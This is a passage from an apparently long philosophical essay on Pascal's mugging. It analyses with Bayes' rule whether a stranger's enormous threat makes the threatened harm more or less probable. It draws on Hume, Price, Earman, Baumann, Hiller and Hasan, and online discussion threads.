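One of the cap's two sources is the liar's interest in the highest number. When liars have no preference, a larger urn makes any particular lie less likely, so the likelihood ratio grows with N and cancels the falling prior. A liar who prefers the highest number names it half the time in an urn of any size, so the likelihood ratio stops growing. Without this effect, which the argument about motives correctly identifies, the expected value in the last column of the table would rise without limit.

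The other source is the prior of 1/N, which Laplace builds into the urn. In his comparison, N is both the number of lives promised and the number of equally likely possibilities, so doubling the promise halves its prior probability. Craig had no reason to accept this, because he based the probability of Christ's promise on the history of the people who passed it on, and nothing in that history makes an eternity of happiness one of infinitely many equally likely possibilities. Pascal at one point compares the question of God's existence to a coin toss.

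Suppose a believer gives the promise a prior probability of one in a million, however many lives it involves. The witness's interest still limits the likelihood ratio to 18, so his word raises the probability to about 18 in a million. A promise of a billion lives then has an expected value of about 18,000 lives, and a promise of a trillion, about 18 million. The expected value has no upper limit as the promise grows. The same is true if the prior falls more slowly than 1/N, where N is the number of lives promised.

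For a victim in an alley, the prior may be much lower than Laplace's, because the mugger probably has no powers. Suppose the victim thinks there is one chance in a million that anything has come out of the urn, and divides that chance equally among the N numbers. With the same likelihood ratio of 18, the promise is worth at most about 18 millionths of a util, so he can safely keep a wallet worth 1 util. But if he later decides that someone with such powers could grant a huge number of happy days as easily as a small one, he can no longer divide the chance this way, and the mugger's offer may again be worth more than the wallet.

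## When a threat makes its own truth less probable

Laplace's interested witness makes the highest number more probable by announcing it, even though he has a strong motive to lie. The argument from the maximising mugger works only if the speaker makes his claim less probable by stating it.

### The exact condition

As before, a threat counts against itself only if the mugger is less likely to make it when it is true than when it is false:

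P(H(n) | T(n)) < P(H(n)) if and only if P(T(n) | H(n)) < P(T(n) | not H(n))

The rule applies as long as the victim is initially uncertain about both the harm and what the mugger will say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the matching rule for favourable evidence the Weak Likelihood Principle.

The same article points out that if E makes H more probable, then H makes E more probable. Evidence against a hypothesis works the same way, which gives the victim a simple test. He can imagine learning for certain that refusing will cause the harm, and ask whether this would make him expect the threat more or less. The threat is evidence that refusing won't cause the harm only if he would expect it less.

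### A probable lie can still be evidence

Being very sure that a speaker is lying is not enough to make his words count against what he says, contrary to the argument from the maximising mugger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes total evidence, the overall balance of reasons for a hypothesis, from incremental evidence, the change that new data makes to that balance. "The mugger is almost certainly lying" is a judgement about total evidence. If the threat raises the probability of the harm from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the victim can still be almost certain that the mugger is lying, even though the threat has made the harm a thousand times more probable.

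It may seem to help that a maximiser would name the same number whatever the truth. But this only makes his words worthless. Suppose the victim believes with probability m that the mugger is a maximiser, who names this particular number with probability a whether or not the threat is true. Otherwise the mugger is sincere and makes the threat only if it is true, in which case he also does so with probability a. If the mugger's type tells us nothing about H(n) in advance, the likelihood ratio is

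[m × a + (1 − m) × a] / (m × a) = 1/m

A victim who is 90% sure that he is facing a maximiser gets a ratio of about 1.11, and one who is 99.99% sure gets about 1.0001. As his suspicion grows, the ratio falls towards 1, where the threat has no effect on his beliefs, but it never drops below 1. A ratio below 1 requires speakers who tend to keep quiet when the threat is true, or who lie more often than not, like the witness in Laplace's example of an urn with two numbers.

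In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), the philosopher of science John Earman draws the same distinction for witnesses to miracles. Suppose a witness would report a miracle 60% of the time when none had happened and 70% of the time when one had. She is a terrible witness by ordinary standards, but her report still makes the miracle more probable, and enough independent witnesses like her could make it almost certain. If the percentages were reversed, each additional witness would make the miracle less probable.

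### The precision of the number

The mugger's number creates a bigger obstacle. A liar can choose from infinitely many numbers but can name only one, so the probabilities of his choices add up to at most one. However strongly liars prefer large numbers, most large numbers have very little chance of being named.

None of the works discussed so far contains the following proof, but it needs little more than this fact. Suppose that people whose threats are genuine state the true size of the harm with at least some fixed probability d, however large the harm is. That is, P(T(n) | H(n)) ≥ d for every whole number n. Then:

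1. The mugger makes only one threat, so P(T(1)) + P(T(2)) + P(T(3)) + ... ≤ 1.
2. At most 1/d sizes of threat can therefore have a probability of d or more. If there were more of them, their probabilities would add up to more than one.
3. For every other n, P(T(n)) < d ≤ P(T(n) | H(n)). Supposing the threat true makes it more probable that the mugger would utter it, so hearing it makes H(n) more probable.

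If genuine threateners state their number at least one time in 1,000, at most 1,000 sizes of threat can fail to be evidence for themselves, and every threat larger than those is evidence for itself. This evidence gets stronger without limit as n grows, because P(T(n)) shrinks towards zero while P(T(n) | H(n)) stays at 1/1,000 or above. The argument from the maximising mugger leads to the opposite conclusion, that threats beyond some size are evidence against themselves.

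A threat usually makes the harm it describes more probable, but it can make the harm less probable if it names a number that liars favour. Suppose liars threaten 3^^^^3 deaths one time in ten, and genuine threateners state their true number one time in a hundred. A threat to kill 3^^^^3 people then makes those deaths less probable. But liars hardly ever think of 3^^^^3 + 17, so a threat to kill that many people makes those deaths more probable, although the two harms are practically the same size.

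The victim may fairly object that he only cares whether the stranger has any powers, not about the exact number. The probability that the stranger has powers and the probability that he would cause exactly the harm he names can move in opposite directions. Suppose one stranger in a million has the power to cause some vast harm and will use it if the victim refuses. There are 1,000 possible sizes of harm, all equally likely, and 1% of these dangerous strangers announce the true size. Of the harmless strangers, 10% make a false threat, and their threats are spread evenly over the 1,000 sizes.

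| Hypothesis | Before the threat | After the threat |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger is dangerous | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| Refusing will cause exactly the harm he named | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |

The threat makes it ten times less probable that the stranger is dangerous, because harmless strangers make threats more often than dangerous ones do. But it makes the harm he named a hundred times more probable, because it rules out the other 999 sizes. Somebody who feels reassured by the mugger's absurd claim may be thinking of the probability that he is dangerous, whereas the counter-evidence claim is about the probability of the harm he named.

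People who could carry out such a threat might not state the true number they could kill. In the thread under *Pascal's Mugging*, one commenter suggested that someone with the power to destroy vast populations would do better to exaggerate it by "an order of magnitude or two" and ask for six dollars, or ten. Another replied that 3^^^3 deaths are already more than enough to extract five dollars, so he might as well tell the truth. If the first commenter is right, a threat of size n could count against a harm of size n, but it would then be evidence for a harm of n/10 or n/100, which is still enormous when n is 3^^^^3.

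### Hume, Price and the lottery

Philosophers argued about improbable testimony long before Pascal's mugging. In "Of Miracles", from the *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume held that testimony loses force "in proportion as the fact is more or less unusual". He approved of the Roman saying "I should not believe such a story were it told to me by Cato". His general maxim was that no testimony establishes a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. When somebody claims to have seen a dead man restored to life, Hume weighs the chance that this person is deceiving or deceived against the chance that the event happened, and rejects the greater miracle. Millican (2025) notes in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* that philosophers still disagree about what the argument means and whether it works.

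Richard Price, who had arranged the publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, answered Hume in the last of his *Four Dissertations* (1767). *The True Title of Bayes’s Essay* (2013) calls this dissertation a direct probabilistic challenge to Hume. Price observed that we constantly accept weak testimony for events that were very improbable beforehand. The odds against any particular lottery result exceed "all conception", but an ordinary report of the result leaves us in no doubt. He also imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine uncommon stories, such as a woman giving birth to triplets. If we rejected all nine because each event is rarer than a newspaper error, we would treat a source that is right six times in nine as if it were never right.

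Price concluded that improbability "as such" does not weaken testimony. He thought that if a witness has no motive to deceive and her senses mislead her one time in ten, her report gives any event a probability of 9/10. He applied this to a witness who reports that a ball drawn in the dark from a heap of 100 black and white balls was black. Earman shows that the rule works for numbered lottery tickets but fails for coloured balls, because a mistaken witness can then give only one wrong answer, as in Laplace's urn with one white ball. If the witness mistakes either colour for the other one time in ten, Bayes' rule gives the following figures for Price's three heaps.

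| Black balls out of 100 | Probability of black before the report | Price's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 33% | 90% | 82% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 8% |

Hume was right that we should believe the witness less as the event becomes rarer. But in every row of the table, her report makes a black ball more probable, with a likelihood ratio of 9. This supports Price's narrower point that improbabilities are not a "counter-evidence" that invalidates testimony in proportion to their size.

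Hume's maxim is also about when to believe a story, which isn't the victim's question. A story that is probably false fails Hume's test, but a victim who maximises expected utility may still have to pay to avoid a harm he is almost certain will never happen. McGrew quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie's view that some other explanation of a miracle report "will always be much more likely" than the miracle. This too is about what to believe, and it could be true even if every such report made the miracle more probable.

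Hume comes closest to treating a claim as evidence against itself when he writes that, in the case of miracles, "the testimony destroys itself". But his reason is that rival religions each have their own miracles, so the witnesses for one religion are in effect witnesses against the others. That reason doesn't carry over to Pascal's Mugging, where the mugger is the only witness.

Robert Fogelin, a critic of miracles, describes Henry, who tells one tall tale after another about meeting celebrities. Fogelin takes Henry to show that a low prior probability can by itself make testimony unbelievable. McGrew's *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* attributes Henry's loss of credibility to the number of separate stories. Each meeting would have been an independent coincidence, so his stories together are like a claim to have won several lotteries. The mugger makes only one claim, and its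 low prior probability does not make his words evidence against it.

Price did think improbable stories deserve suspicion when they give people a reason to lie. He wrote that we would believe at once that number 1500 came out first in a lottery but would hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally likely. He also imagined a group betting that a particular number will come out first. If somebody who knows about the bet reports that number, the group will doubt him, even if he has no money on it. They will believe a stranger who has never heard of the bet, because he probably had "nothing but the reality of the fact" to make him choose that number.

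A threat of 3^^^^3 deaths resembles the report that number 1 came out first, since both use the kind of number a liar would pick. But Price asks only whether we should hesitate to believe the report. He does not suggest that the report makes number 1 less likely to have come out first.

### Why somebody with such powers would want five dollars

The best argument that a large threat is evidence against itself starts from how small the demand is. Somebody with magic powers from outside the Matrix would hardly need five dollars. In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, one reader imagined a mugger who had made small threats before and always kept his word, and suggested that this record would make his enormous threat at least slightly more credible. Another reader thought it far more probable that the man had developed a brain disease that made him lie than that he had acquired such powers and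 still had "nothing better to do than hit me up for spare change".

Somebody objected that the threat was still some evidence for its own truth. The reply was that a person with these powers would probably put them to better use. Under Bayes' rule, if he would be less likely to make the threat if it were true than if it were false, then the threat is "evidence against, not evidence for" its own truth.

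Other replies in the thread settle less than they seem to. People tend to keep their word, but as before, this is little help with a mugger like this one. One reader wrote that the threat is at least "a shred of Bayesian evidence", and others agreed that it could not be zero evidence. This is probably true, but nonzero evidence can count for or against the threat being true.

A more serious difficulty is that the mugger's lack of interest in money may make H(n) itself improbable, rather than making the threat improbable if H(n) is true. H(n) is the hypothesis that refusing to pay will cause the harm, not just that the stranger has great powers. A being who doesn't care about five dollars is unlikely to punish anybody for withholding it, so H(n) is improbable before the mugger says a word. But if H(n) is true, he probably does want the money, whatever his motive. He then has a good reason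 to announce the threat, since a threat that nobody hears won't make anybody pay.

The argument can survive this objection if the beings who would punish a refusal mostly have reasons to keep quiet. A being who secretly tests people's generosity, for instance, would spoil the test by announcing the penalty. The mugger's failure to prove his powers can also be evidence, since somebody who could simulate 3^^^^3 people could presumably offer a small demonstration first. If we would expect a demonstration from a genuine threatener, then a bare threat makes the harm less probable, just as a failed search of a room makes it less probable that the lost keys are there. In that case, though, it is the missing demonstration that counts against the harm, and it would count just as much if the mugger had named a smaller number that was equally hard to believe.

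The argument depends on guesses about how beings nobody has met would behave, and small changes to those guesses can reverse the result. Suppose ordinary strangers make a certain threat with probability 10^−4, and genuine threateners make it with probability 10^−6. The likelihood ratio is then 1/100, so the threat is evidence against the harm. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that the being might be threatening people just to test them. If the victim thinks that one genuine threatener in a hundred is such a tester and would make the threat one time in ten, the average probability for all genuine threateners rises to about 10^−3. That raises the likelihood ratio to about 10 and makes the threat evidence for the harm.

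The proof about the precision of the number is also a problem for the argument from motive. For every sufficiently large threat to be counter-evidence, P(T(n) | H(n)) would have to keep falling as n grows, at least as fast as the probability that anybody names n at all. But a being who can kill a billion people already has no use for five dollars, and it is hard to see why a being who can kill 3^^^^3 people should be much less likely to ask. If genuine threateners make their threat with probability 10^−6 whatever its size, the proof still applies, and at most a million sizes of threat can be counter-evidence.

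### Less probable, but still worth paying

Suppose, all the same, that the argument from motive succeeds for the threat in question. The mugger threatens a harm of 10^30 utils, a round number that liars might well choose. Before he speaks, the victim gives H(n) a probability of 10^−20. A genuine threatener would make this threat with probability 10^−6 and anybody else with probability 10^−4. Bayes' rule gives

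P(H(n) | T(n)) ≈ (10^−20 × 10^−6) / 10^−4 = 10^−22

The threat has made the harm a hundred times less probable. For the moment, we can ignore the possibility that paying causes the harm.

| | Probability of H(n) | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the threat | 10^−20 | 10^10 utils |
| After the threat | 10^−22 | 10^8 utils |

The victim should be relieved to hear the threat, since it removes 99% of his expected loss. But the remaining 10^8 utils are still far more than the 1 util his wallet is worth, so paying still has the higher expected utility. Refusing would be the better choice only if the threat lowered the probability of the harm below 10^−30. For that to happen, the probability that a genuine threatener makes the threat would have to be less than 10^−14, a hundred million times lower than in the example.

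In this example, the victim had a strong reason to pay before the mugger threatened him, because a 10^−20 probability of a harm of 10^30 utils is an expected harm of 10^10 utils. If he gives the same prior probability to every stranger who asks him for five dollars, he has a hundred times more reason to pay one who asks politely and makes no threat than to pay the mugger.

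## Whether disbelief turns into a reason not to pay

C(n) is the hypothesis that paying will cause the harm, and H(n) is the hypothesis that refusing will. According to the fourth step of the argument from the maximising mugger, C(n) is more probable than H(n) once the victim is sure enough that the mugger is maximising. The victim would then have a positive reason to keep his wallet, and a bigger threat would make that reason stronger.

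### Why powerless liars make no difference

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis once the mugger has spoken:

P(H(n) | T(n)) = P(H(n)) × P(T(n) | H(n)) / P(T(n))

P(C(n) | T(n)) = P(C(n)) × P(T(n) | C(n)) / P(T(n))

Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of H(n) against C(n):

P(H(n) | T(n)) / P(C(n) | T(n)) = [P(H(n)) / P(C(n))] × [P(T(n) | H(n)) / P(T(n) | C(n))]

This formula is not in the original argument, but it follows from Bayes' rule alone. The overall probability of the threat, P(T(n)), cancels out. Nearly all of that probability comes from strangers who have no powers and will cause no harm whatever the victim does, so how often they lie does not affect the odds.

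We can see this by extending the previous section's example. There, the harm was 10^30 utils, H(n) had a prior probability of 10^−20, and a genuine threatener made the threat with probability 10^−6. Suppose C(n) has the same prior as H(n), and a being who would cause the harm only if paid makes the threat half as often as a genuine threatener.

| How often a powerless stranger makes this threat | Probability of H(n) after the threat | Probability of C(n) after the threat | Extra expected harm from refusing |
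|---|---|---|---|
| One time in 10,000 | 10^−22 | 5 × 10^−23 | 50,000,000 utils |
| One time in 100 | 10^−24 | 5 × 10^−25 | 500,000 utils |
| Every time | 10^−26 | 5 × 10^−27 | 5,000 utils |

The victim's belief in the threat falls by a factor of 10,000 from the first row to the last, but H(n) stays twice as probable as C(n). Even if every powerless stranger he met made this threat, he should still hand over a wallet worth 1 util.

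The threat also leaves him worse off than if the mugger had said nothing. Before the mugger spoke, the two hypotheses were equally probable, so their expected harms cancelled and he had no reason to give his wallet to a stranger who asked for it without a threat. The threat makes H(n) at least a hundred times less probable, but it makes C(n) even less probable than H(n), so he now ought to pay.

The argument's author compared the mugger's unsupported claim to a failed search. Suppose your lost keys are in one of your two coat pockets or in the kitchen. If you search both pockets equally well and find nothing, the kitchen becomes more likely, but you have no new reason to prefer the left pocket to the right. H(n) and C(n) are like the two pockets, since each requires a stranger with enormous powers. Doubting the mugger mostly raises the probability that nothing will happen.

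The maximising motive alone does not favour C(n) over H(n). A maximiser names the same number whatever his powers, so he is equally likely to make the threat under either hypothesis, and the odds stay where they were. If there is some chance that the mugger is sincere, and would make the threat only if H(n) were true, the odds shift towards H(n). If the priors are equal and both types make true threats equally often, the odds of H(n) to C(n) become 1/m, where m is the victim's initial probability that the mugger is a maximiser. A victim who is 99.99% sure that the mugger is a maximiser still faces about a million utils more expected harm from refusing than from paying. To keep his wallet, he would have to put the chance of sincerity below about one in ten billion. Paying would still be no more dangerous than refusing, but the two dangers would be close enough to equal for the loss of the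 wallet to decide.

### Who would threaten the opposite of what he will do?

A reversal is possible if C(n) was already more probable than H(n) before the mugger spoke, but it is hard to see why it would be. One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* saw no obvious reason why anyone would torture people only if he were paid. Another noted that people seldom kill when they have nothing to gain, and a mugger gains nothing by killing once his victim has refused and walked away. Someone replied that the mugger would still be more likely to kill after a refusal than after a payment.

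If the priors are equal, a reversal needs a speaker who is more likely to make the threat when paying would cause the harm than when paying would prevent it. One LessWrong contributor described such a speaker under the heading of a "presumption of unfriendliness". In a song the contributor quotes, the devil warns Pascal that ending a certain song and dance would be infinitely bad. But the devil wants bad things to happen, so following his advice is more likely to cause the infinite harm than to prevent it. The contributor wondered whether this applies to any mind with different goals from ours. The greater the promised effect, the less likely it may be that two minds with different goals would both welcome it.

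The maximising mugger wants only money, but the devil wants the harm itself and uses the threat to get it. If enough of the beings with such powers were like the devil, C(n) would be more probable than H(n). Any fixed advantage for C(n) would be enough to justify refusing, so the odds would not have to keep shifting as n grew.

But a devil who can cause the harm unaided doesn't need Pascal's money. If he will cause it whether or not Pascal pays, the harm appears on both sides of the calculation and makes no difference to the decision. He matters only if his power somehow depends on Pascal's paying, which is a further assumption. A being can also have different goals from the victim without wanting the opposite. One who wants five dollars and doesn't care about 3^^^^3 lives is extremely unfriendly, but he may well mean his threat.

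The contributor thought Pascal should end the dance when he would have ended it anyway, which amounts to treating the odds as even. The contributor did not recommend doing the opposite of what the devil advises, since a clever devil would expect that. The contributor had come to doubt the whole approach, partly because the same advice had followed from a second idea, which assumed that powerful beings are roughly friendly.

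Beings that test people could also produce a reversal. Suppose that one in a hundred of the beings who would punish payment is testing for gullibility, like the testers in the previous section, and that none of the beings who would punish refusal are testers. The threat then has a probability of about 10^−3 under C(n) and 10^−6 under H(n), which makes C(n) about a thousand times more probable than H(n). But if one in a hundred of the beings who would punish refusal is testing for generosity, and makes the threat just as readily, the two hypotheses are again equally probable.

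The victim therefore needs to know which response the tester would reward. One reader of *Pascal's Mugging* thought the most likely tester would be checking whether our simulation calculates expected utility coherently, and would shut it down if it failed. On the naive calculation, that is a reason to pay. A commenter on *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead imagined a tester who would destroy the world if and only if the commenter handed over the money. Nobody in either discussion had evidence about what such beings want.

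### Whether the two dangers cancel

As a reason not to pay, cancellation requires a weaker assumption than reversal, only that H(n) and C(n) are equally probable. Several readers of *Pascal's Mugging* defended this view. Tom McCabe asked how a calculation that starts with no data could give anything but zero. Another reader argued that the reversed hypothesis is as simple as the original and has the same evidence behind it, so there is no reason to think either is more probable. A third told Yudkowsky that anyone who considers such large numbers must admit that they may have "got the sign wrong".

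Yudkowsky replied that these are different scenarios, and that an AI which calculated their probabilities without a bias toward making them equal would not reliably find them exactly equal. Even a difference of 2 to the power of minus a googolplex, where a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros, would settle the decision. A difference could easily arise under a simplicity prior such as Solomonoff's, which halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its program. If punishing refusal takes one bit more to describe than punishing payment, it starts out half as probable.

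In the example with a harm of 10^30 utils and a probability of 10^−22, the expected harm is 10^8 utils. The victim can be sure that keeping a wallet worth 1 util is the better choice only if the two probabilities agree to within one part in 100 million. If the mugger threatens 10^40 utils and the probability stays the same, they must agree to within one part in 10^18. For a threat of 3^^^^3, they must in practice be exactly equal. A reader made the same point about the rival gods in Pascal's wager, writing that "any imperfection in the mirror" is enough to bring the wager back.

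Exact equality is a reasonable assumption about typing "QWERTYUIOP", since the typist knows nothing that favours one outcome over the other. The mugger's victim, however, has heard him threaten one thing and not its opposite. A LessWrong commenter illustrated this with increasingly exotic weapons. An ordinary gunman might shoot only people who pay him, but we know enough about muggers to think this less likely than shooting only people who refuse. If he claims to have a ray gun or a black-hole generator instead, we should be more doubtful that he has the weapon, but we have no new reason to doubt that refusal, rather than payment, would make him fire it.

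Sanjay's *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* tries to turn cancellation into a general rule. Under this rule, if an argument for an action seems to support an incompatible action equally well, we should treat it as a Pascal's mugging and ignore it. For example, for every mugger, there might be an unseen "anti-mugger" who will grant Pascal 100 quadrillion utils for keeping his wallet.

A commenter objected that the two would have to be almost exactly equally probable. Some philosophers hold that testimony is a basic source of evidence, so that someone's saying something is always at least a slight reason to believe it. Even if these philosophers are probably wrong, the victim shouldn't be certain that they are, and his doubt makes a mugger who actually speaks to him slightly more credible than one he has imagined. In the example above, a difference of only 1% would be worth a million utils.

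Sanjay answered that he could make the anti-mugger's reward large enough to outweigh any such edge. Another commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, no expected-value calculation could justify doing anything. We could equally imagine a demon who will torture everybody on Earth if we give to an animal charity, and make the torture as bad as we like. This objection seems right, because an expected-utility maximiser has to weigh all the possibilities by their probabilities and can't choose the size of one to get the answer he wants.

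Another problem with Sanjay's test is that two opposite actions can be equally good and both be better than doing nothing, as one of Sanjay's own examples shows. A prophet who has never been wrong predicts that her country will probably explode. Its people can save it only by all stamping the correct foot, and stamping the wrong one will destroy it at once. Nobody knows which foot is correct, so under Sanjay's test they should ignore a proposal to stamp the left. But a commenter pointed out that they are likely to die if they do nothing, whereas stamping gives them an even chance of survival.

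### Many muggers in the alley

Hiller and Hasan give the most careful defence of cancellation. They call it the "many muggers" response, after the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. It starts with the stranger suggesting that one of the mugger's companions in the alley might reward Pascal for saying no, perhaps with 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss. The mugger calls this outlandish, but Pascal reminds him that they are reluctant to give any possible event a probability of zero, a principle the mugger had relied on himself.

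The proposal depends on what Hiller and Hasan call decision-theoretic salience. A possibility is salient in this sense when the agent has included it in his calculation, even if only as part of a long series whose members he never considers individually. Pascal may leave a newly salient possibility out of his calculation if he realises that an opposing possibility he had neglected cancels it. If the mugger raises a series of possibilities, Pascal needs a matching series in which each member cancels one of the mugger's.

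Pascal first suggests that all outlandish events might share the same minimum probability. The stranger corrects him, because two independent events are less likely to happen together than either one is on its own. The outlandish events that could follow if Pascal gives up his wallet need only match, in probability, those that could follow if he keeps it. For example, if the mugger takes the wallet home, it might grow wings and fly into the mugger's sink. If Pascal keeps it, it might fly into Pascal's sink, which is just as likely as far as anyone can tell.

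Hiller and Hasan do not allow Pascal to ignore small probabilities in general. If Pascal drives his car, the emissions have a slight chance of making the world worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so he should count the difference. The mugger objects that any large probability can be divided into tiny ones. He might be about to knock Pascal out, but the chance that he will do it in any particular quadrillionth of a second is tiny, so he asks whether Pascal must ignore the danger. The stranger replies that stepping back makes the blow less likely at every instant, so the possibilities for and against stepping back don't match.

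The same condition limits Hiller and Hasan's reply to the mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021). This mugger doesn't claim to have magical powers. He uses research on existential risk and realistic estimates of the minute chance that everyday actions affect humanity's long-term future. Hiller and Hasan accept that their reply works against him only to the extent that these risks have symmetrical counterparts. They think at least some of them do, but leave their reasons for another occasion.

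The mugger's best objection is that he is standing there and has given his word, while the companions' generosity is "just idle speculations". Hiller and Hasan answer that some of the possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but Pascal has no reason to think that either set is worth more overall. They add that somebody with transdimensional powers would have little need to mug Pascal, so the mugging is evidence against the powers. They conclude that the mugger's testimony should not make Pascal more confident that it is true.

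Evidence against the mugger's powers makes it less likely that he will punish either refusal or payment. It can favour refusing only if the danger of paying comes from somebody else, such as the companions in the alley. Suppose they might cause harm instead of granting bliss, and the threat is again 10^30 utils. The mugger's words have no bearing on what a silent companion would do, so if the probability that a companion will punish payment was 10^−20 before the threat, it is still 10^−20 afterwards. The probability that the mugger will punish refusal has meanwhile fallen to 10^−22. Paying now looks a hundred times more dangerous than refusing, as the fourth step requires.

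But a silent companion might punish refusal too.

| Who would cause the harm | Probability of harm if Pascal refuses | Probability of harm if Pascal pays |
|---|---|---|
| A silent companion | 10^−20 | 10^−20 |
| The mugger | 10^−22 | 5 × 10^−23 |

The companion who would punish payment and the companion who would punish refusal cancel each other out, leaving only the difference between the two things the mugger might do. If Pascal uses the first companion to offset the mugger's threat instead, nothing offsets the second. The expected harms of paying and refusing cannot be equal unless the mugger's word is no evidence at all of what he will do.

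Pascal might reply that he has no idea whether the companions are more dangerous to people who pay or to people who refuse. But if this uncertainty favours neither side, it averages out in the expected utility calculation, and the mugger's slight advantage still determines what Pascal should do. Pascal could avoid this by declining to give exact probabilities, but earlier in the dialogue he concedes that he has no independent reason for doing so. Hiller and Hasan's proposal explains why Pascal needn't give his wallet to every passer-by who might conceivably reward him, but it is less convincing when someone has actually made a claim, as the mugger has.

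### Threatening the opposite

Suppose the victim has good reason to believe in a reversal after all. The priors are still 10^−20, the harm is 10^30 utils, and powerless strangers make the threat with probability 10^−4. A being who would punish refusal makes it with probability 10^−6, but one who would punish payment now makes it with probability 2 × 10^−6. After the threat, H(n) has a probability of 10^−22 and C(n) has a probability of 2 × 10^−22.

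The expected utility of refusing is then −100,000,000 utils, and that of paying is −200,000,001. The victim keeps his wallet, as most people think he should, but refusing is better by 100,000,001 utils, and the wallet accounts for only one of them. If 1 util is a happy day, he should give up more than 270,000 years of happiness rather than hand over 10 livres. He is almost certain that nothing would happen if he paid, but the tiny probability that something would happen outweighs everything else he cares about. When a reader of *Pascal’s Mugging* suggested that the difference might favour refusing, Yudkowsky replied, "Let the differential be negative. Same problem."

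A thief who knows how this victim reasons can also make him pay, by threatening to cause the harm if the victim *does* hand over the wallet. If the victim applies the same suspicion to this threat, he will conclude that refusing is twice as likely as paying to cause the harm.

| What the thief threatens | Expected utility of paying | Expected utility of refusing | What the victim does |
|---|---|---|---|
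| Harm if the victim refuses | −200,000,001 | −100,000,000 | Keeps his wallet |
| Harm if the victim pays | −100,000,001 | −200,000,000 | Hands it over |

The same trick works for things other than money. Somebody who wanted the victim to stay at home could threaten enormous harm unless the victim went out.

The victim might try to protect himself by treating a threat as a reason to do the opposite only when obeying it would benefit the speaker. He would then have to work out what each speaker wants, and a thief could send a friend who appeared to have no interest in the wallet. The friend could threaten harm for refusing to pay if the victim trusted him, or for paying if the victim suspected him too.

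## How fast belief must fall as the threat grows

A victim who counts on a reversal, in which paying causes the harm, has to know what unseen beings would do to people who pay. If his expected loss from refusing never exceeded the value of his wallet, he could refuse every threat without knowing this, and any chance of a reversal would only strengthen his case. But such a cap strictly limits what he can believe about muggers.

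### What a cap requires

A condition for a cap follows from Bayes' rule in a few lines. Let g(n) be the probability that the mugger threatens a harm of size n and the threat is genuine. Then

P(H(n) | T(n)) = g(n) / P(T(n))

If the expected loss from refusing, n × P(H(n) | T(n)), stays below a limit K, it follows that

n × g(n) < K × P(T(n))

Now add up both sides over every n. The mugger makes only one threat, so the probabilities P(T(n)) add up to at most one, and

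1 × g(1) + 2 × g(2) + 3 × g(3) + ... ≤ K

The left-hand side is the harm the victim should expect from genuine threats before he hears the number. There can be no cap unless this sum is finite, however strongly liars prefer large numbers, because the sum does not include liars. If g(n) falls as 1/n², for example, the terms fall as 1/n, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. The argument from the maximising mugger is about why people lie, so it cannot establish a cap without a further claim about people who tell the truth.

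A finite sum is still not enough. Suppose liars choose n with probability proportional to 1/n², so that a threat twice as large is a quarter as common. Nearly all threats are lies, so P(T(n)) falls at about the same rate, and g(n) must then fall at least as fast as 1/n³. The table shows the expected loss in utils from refusing, assuming that lies outnumber genuine threats by a million to one at n = 1.

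| How fast g(n) falls | Threat of 10^6 | Threat of 10^12 | Threat of 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As 1/n² | 1 | 1,000,000 | 10^12 |
| As 1/n^2.5 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |
| As 1/n³ | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

When g(n) falls as 1/n^2.5, the sum is finite but there is no cap. The victim's average loss over all the threats he might hear is small because he will probably never hear a huge one, but if he does, he should pay.

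Since g(n) equals P(H(n)) × P(T(n) | H(n)), it can fall because larger harms are less likely to begin with or because the people who could cause them are less likely to say so.

### Baumann's number games

Baumann (2009), in *Counting On Numbers*, replied to Bostrom in the same issue of *Analysis*. In his first game, you name a number, then I name one, and I win if mine is higher. Few people would agree to go first. In his second game, you name n, then I name m, and I win if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, since I win whenever m is greater than n. In a third game, you choose between keeping something you own and giving it up for a chance of something with utility m.

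In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will deliver at one in 10^16 before he hears the offer, and the mugger then offers 10^18 happy days. If the mugger had gone first, Pascal could have answered one in 10^19, and the offer's expected value would have been a tenth of a util. The Pascal in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue complains that the mugging depends entirely on this order, because whoever goes second can always win.

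Even though Pascal goes second, he can't lower his probability just to win, because it is supposed to reflect his evidence. When a reader of Yudkowsky's *Pascal’s Mugging* said that anybody who can talk about 3^^^^3 can also talk about 1/3^^^^3, Yudkowsky answered that we have to calculate the probability and can't set it to anything we like.

Baumann therefore needs a reason for the probability to depend on the offer. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net, reports that he calls a probability independent of the amount "extremely implausible" but offers no further justification. The essay tries to justify the claim by arguing that the mugger could promise infinitely many different amounts, and that if each had at least some minimum probability of being paid, the probabilities would add up to something absurd.

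This argument fails because each probability of payment is conditional on a different promise, so the probabilities don't have to add up to one. Similarly, a fair coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads whatever number a stranger has just named. Pascal can coherently assign the same probability of payment to every promise, but he can't assume that this probability will still be right once he has heard the number.

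### The same magic for any amount

Bostrom's Pascal doubted the larger sums because the mugger probably didn't have that much money, but this reason doesn't apply if the mugger uses magic. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010), a LessWrong post, makes this objection to Baumann. The mugger would use the same mechanism to deliver any amount, so Pascal's belief should depend on whether the mugger has that mechanism, not on how much he promises.

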